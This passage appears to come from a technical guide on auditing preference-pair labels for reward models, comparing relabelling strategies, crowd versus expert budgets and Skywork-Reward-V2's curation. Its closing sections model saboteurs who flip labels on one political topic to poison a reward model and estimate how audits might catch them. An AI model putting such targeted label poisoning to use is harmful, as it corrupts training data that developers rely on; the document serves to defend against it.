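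### Which labels to relabel first

Most tests of relabelling order come from ordinary classification, where each item belongs to one of several categories. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, set out to get as many correct labels as possible from a fixed number of new annotations. Their method ranks each item by

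(loss on the recorded label) − (entropy of the model's prediction).

A large loss suggests the label is wrong. High entropy means the model's prediction is uncertain, so annotators would probably need several attempts to agree on the item. Subtracting the entropy from the loss ranks clear mistakes ahead of difficult cases. One annotator after another relabels the top item until one answer has a majority, and then the process moves to the next item. The process also occasionally retrains the model on the corrected labels.

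For a preference pair with a single label, the entropy term hardly matters. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the score simplifies to

(1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/p].

Among labels with p below one half, this falls steadily as p rises, so it gives the same order as ranking by loss alone. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the term had a smaller effect on a dataset with two categories, and omitted it for that dataset.

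Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method by simulation on two image collections with judgements from several people. On about 27,000 chest X-rays with 12.7% of labels wrong, the basic version reached 90% correct labels with a third of the annotations that random relabelling needed. On everyday photographs with 15% wrong, it needed two-fifths as many. These targets are modest, since getting from 12.7% wrong to 10% means correcting only about a fifth of the errors. They also warn that the model can learn errors that follow a consistent pattern, which then stay hidden.

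They recommend cleaning the evaluation labels before the training labels. In one test with 40% of evaluation labels wrong, the worse of two models appeared better. Relabelling 10% of the evaluation set was just enough to rank them correctly. For preference data, this is a reason to pay for a trusted validation set early, because influence scores and comparisons between cleaned datasets both depend on it.

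### When to stop asking about a pair

With a majority of three, a pair needs a second new answer only if the first one contradicts the recorded label. With 13% error rates, a wrong label needs 1.87 new answers on average and a correct one needs 1.13.

The next table applies this to 100 flagged pairs, 47 of them mislabeled, where each crowd answer costs 1 and each expert verdict costs 5.

| Who relabels | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Cost per net correction |
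|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who err on 13% of these pairs | 36 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Annotators who err on 35% | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| Annotators who err on 60% | 8 | 19 | More errors than before |
| Expert who never errs | 47 | 0 | 10.6 |

Crowd answers are the better use of the budget as long as the annotators err on fewer than about a third of the flagged pairs. When the ranking is designed to detect length bias, they could err much more often, because many of them may share the bias. A small trial on pairs with expert verdicts would show which row applies.

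*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) uses a single score to choose between relabelling an old item and labelling a new one. An item's score is a weighted average of the model's probability for the current best label, the support each annotator's answer gives that label, and a neutral value (50% when there are two options). The item with the lowest score gets the next answer.

Suppose all the weights are equal and each annotator's answer is treated as 87% likely to be right. If the model gives the recorded label of a pair with one answer a probability of 30%, the pair scores (30 + 50 + 87)/3, or 56%. A new pair on which the model is 70% confident scores (70 + 50)/2, or 60%, so the old pair gets the next answer. If a second annotator confirms its label, its score rises to 64% and the new pair is next. If the second annotator disagrees, the score is 55% and the old pair gets a third answer. The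 neutral value matters less as answers accumulate, so the method does not keep requesting answers indefinitely for a pair that nobody can settle.

On 2,000 examples of robot sensor readings, the method produced more accurate models than active label cleaning did for the same number of extra labels. The annotators were simulated and made random errors. In a separate comparison, allowing some relabelling was never worse than labelling only new items, but the benefit was large only when more than 20% of answers were wrong.

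### Cleaning old labels or buying new ones

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared ways of spending 12,000 annotations on four language tasks, from spotting offensive statements to answering questions about news articles. One plan used a single label for each of 12,000 examples. Another used the majority of three labels for each of 4,000. Their own plan was to label 10,000 examples once, train a model, and buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 that looked most suspicious.

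Three labels per example did worst on every task. Targeted relabelling did best, but only slightly. When it ranked examples by loss, accuracy averaged 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with 12,000 single labels, while repeated runs typically varied by 0.5 points or more. Choosing the 1,000 examples to relabel at random did worse than not relabelling. On the sentiment task, between 19% and 60% of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on the ranking method. Labelling 8,000 examples and rechecking 2,000 did slightly better on that task than the default split.

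The signal-to-noise measure from the discussion of deletion and flipping predicts the same order. By that measure, N pairs with a share p of wrong labels are as useful for training a model as N(1 − 2p)² error-free pairs. The table assumes preference pairs and annotators with a 13% error rate.

| Use of 12,000 answers | Labels wrong afterwards | Equivalent error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 pairs, one answer each | 13% | 6,570 |
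| 4,000 pairs, three answers each | 4.6% | 3,290 |
| 10,000 pairs, 1,000 random ones rechecked | 12.2% | 5,720 |
| 10,000 pairs, 1,000 rechecked with 57% precision | 8.8% | 6,800 |

With a precision of 47% instead of 57%, the last plan is worth 6,550, about the same as single labels.

The measure also gives a price limit for expert verdicts. Write s for 1 − 2p. Correcting a wrong label adds about 4s to the value of the dataset, and a new label from a typical annotator on a new pair adds s². A verdict that costs as much as c crowd answers is therefore the better purchase only if the label is wrong with a probability of more than

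c s / 4.

If 13% of labels are wrong and an expert verdict costs five times as much as a crowd answer, 92.5% of the labels that experts check must be wrong for verdicts to improve a model as much as new labels bought for the same money. No method of ranking suspect labels comes close to that share. If a verdict costs only twice as much, the share falls to 37%. Experts are therefore an expensive way to improve a model when new pairs are available and the errors are scattered. Their verdicts are worth more when errors favour the same kind of response, because new labels from the same crowd would repeat the bias.

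### Human checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a large application of these ideas to preference data. Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train reward models. Fewer than 20 annotators checked pairs by hand for about nine months. Together they made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is at most about 0.3% of the collection.

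Language models first tagged pairs by how objective and controversial the choice was. People then started with the objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves.

The human checkers' answers also determined which other pairs language models would judge. If the current reward model ranked a human-checked pair wrongly, the system retrieved the eight most similar unchecked pairs and had language models judge them, using human-checked pairs as examples. If the reward model was right with 60% confidence, the system retrieved four pairs, and at 90% confidence it retrieved one. More of the judging therefore went to the kinds of pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence.

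In a single round of the process, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for judgements by language models alone. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while those with the full instructions and tools added 3.2. An auditor may therefore gain more by giving annotators full instructions and tools than by collecting more verdicts.

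Reward models then processed most of the remaining pairs without human help, keeping some labels and flipping others. In a random check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. Flipping is worthwhile when agreement exceeds about 69%, so it looks justified here. When two older public reward models did the filtering, people agreed with only 57% and 61% of the flips. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give no sample size, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

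Prioritising objective pairs makes sense for finding mistakes, because verdicts on them are quicker and more certain, but it leaves contested pairs with the least human checking. About a quarter of the pairs were subjective, and 26% had medium or high controversy. When the team relabelled its human-checked pairs using language models with human examples, the results matched the original verdicts on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. The mismatch rate was therefore more than twice as high on subjective pairs, which people were least likely to check. People agreed with the objectivity tag in only 87% of a sample of 500.

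A saboteur who flipped labels on a divisive subject would have faced little human scrutiny. Discarding undecidable pairs also removes the evidence of how people disagree, and benchmark scores would barely reflect the loss, because most benchmark pairs have a clear winner. Keeping a small random sample of contested pairs would at least show whether the balance of their labels had shifted. Most of the collection was synthetic text, often labeled by language models, so the results may not apply to a crowdsourced dataset.

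They advise stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, on the benchmarks. In their example, half of a $50,000 budget goes to 50,000 human judgements at $0.50 each. The other half is supposed to cover 500,000 judgements by language models at $0.05 each and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each, but the language-model judgements alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for the automatic checks.

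### A budget of 10,000

Suppose 200 annotators each supplied 500 labels, for a total of 100,000. Ten of them answered at random and the other 190 erred on 13% of pairs. The ten then produced 2,500 wrong labels and the other 190 produced 12,350, which makes 14,850 in all. An expert verdict costs 5, an annotator's answer costs 1, and the auditor has 10,000 to spend.

Spending the whole budget on random inspection yields 2,000 verdicts and corrects about 297 labels. Ranked inspection corrects at most 940, if the 47% precision holds as inspection moves down the ranking.

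A mixed plan divides the money as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20 gold answers from each of 200 annotators | 4,000 |
| 100 verdicts to write the gold questions | 500 |
| 300 random verdicts | 1,500 |
| 800 ranked verdicts | 4,000 |

With the earlier limit of six wrong answers, the gold questions catch nearly all ten random answerers. Deleting their work removes about 2,450 wrong labels and as many right ones. About seven honest annotators, who together supplied 3,500 labels, also fail. The auditor can keep most of those labels by giving another 20 questions from the pool of 100 to the 17 or so people who failed. This takes 340 from the budget, enough for 68 ranked verdicts, and fewer than one honest annotator in 190 should fail twice.

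The expert should give the random verdicts after the screening and before the ranked ones, so that they reflect the data that will go into training. The random verdicts can also supply the validation set for length bias, since the expert will probably prefer the shorter response in more than 100 of the 300 pairs, about twice as many as that set needs.

The plans correct and delete different numbers of labels, so the table also shows the gain in equivalent error-free pairs. The uncleaned dataset is equivalent to 49,400 error-free pairs.

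| Plan | Wrong labels corrected | Wrong labels deleted | Right labels deleted | Gain in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | 297 | 0 | 0 | 840 |
| Ranked inspection, at most | 940 | 0 | 0 | 2,680 |
| Mixed, without a retest | 415 | 2,900 | 5,500 | 1,850 |
| Mixed, with a retest | 383 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 3,560 |

The mixed plan with a retest deletes or corrects three times as many wrong labels as ranked inspection, but its gain is only a third larger, because deleting a wrong label gains less than correcting it. Without the retest, the loss of honest work makes the plan worse than the best case for ranked inspection. If precision falls steadily to 30% by the 2,000th label, the gain from ranked inspection drops to 2,190, but the gain from the mixed plan with a retest hardly changes.

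The ranked verdicts are the weakest part of the mixed plan. If the auditor instead spends that 3,660 on new answers for the deleted pairs, from annotators who passed the test, the gain rises from 3,560 to about 4,540. Spending the entire 10,000 on single labels for new pairs, with no audit, would gain about 4,940. That comparison is fair only if all errors are scattered and equally harmful. Skipping the audit also means the developer gets no estimate of the error rate and does not remove the ten annotators who answer at random.

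### The same budget without random answerers

If all 200 annotators are honest, the dataset has 13,000 wrong labels and screening finds nobody worth removing. Ranked inspection gains up to 2,820 error-free pairs. The mixed plan gains about 1,120 with a retest. Without a retest, the auditor deletes the work of seven honest annotators and leaves the dataset with 790 fewer error-free pairs than before the audit. At these prices, the mixed plan with a retest beats the best case for ranked inspection only if at least seven of the 200 annotators answer at random.

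An auditor can't tell from a random sample of 300 whether ten annotators are answering at random, because they would raise the overall error rate only from 13% to 14.85%, a change well within the margin of error.

A shorter first test reduces the risk. The auditor asks everyone ten gold questions, gives 20 more to anyone who gets three or more wrong, and investigates those who get at least six of the 20 wrong. With ten random answerers in the crowd, this takes about 2,700 answers instead of 4,340. It catches 93% of the random answerers instead of 96%, and about one honest annotator fails. With no random answerers, it takes about 2,500. Either way, the auditor saves about 1,600 answers, enough for more than 300 extra verdicts.

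### The same budget with a few careful saboteurs

Suppose that three of the 200 annotators choose their own topics and each reverse 30 correct labels about the same politician. The topic has 300 pairs, so 43% of its labels are wrong. If no gold question covers the topic, each saboteur passes the test as easily as an honest annotator. On average, the 300 random verdicts cover 0.3 of the 90 reversed labels. The 800 ranked verdicts cover fewer than one by chance, unless the validation set contains something similar. The mixed plan therefore misses almost the entire attack.

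Inspecting by topic works better. If the auditor lists 20 sensitive topics, buying 35 verdicts on each costs 3,500 and gives an 80% chance of exposing the attack if its topic is on the list. The same money would buy 700 ranked verdicts, which could correct up to 329 ordinary errors. If the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of such an attack, topic inspection should expose seven reversed labels on average, so it is the better use of the money only if each reversed label does about 46 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

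Collecting 50 second answers per topic is cheaper, at 1,000 for all 20 topics, and has an 87% chance of flagging the poisoned topic if the annotators giving those answers are honest. The same money would correct 94 ordinary errors, so each poisoned label has to do only 12 times as much harm as an ordinary error for the check to break even.

Concentrating the 90 flips on one topic reduces the reward model's score gap there from 1.9 points to 0.3. But the topic is only 0.3% of the dataset, and averaged over all pairs, the reduction is no larger than if the same flips had been scattered. The flips therefore deserve extra weight only if the topic itself matters more, for example because wrong answers about an election matter more than wrong answers about board games. The auditor has to set these weights before dividing the budget, and should also decide which topics go on the list.

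If second answers suggest that a topic's labels are wrong, 35 expert verdicts on that topic cost another 175. If the experts confirm the problem, replacing each of the 300 labels with the majority of three new answers costs at most 900. The auditor should keep 900 in reserve until the checks are finished.
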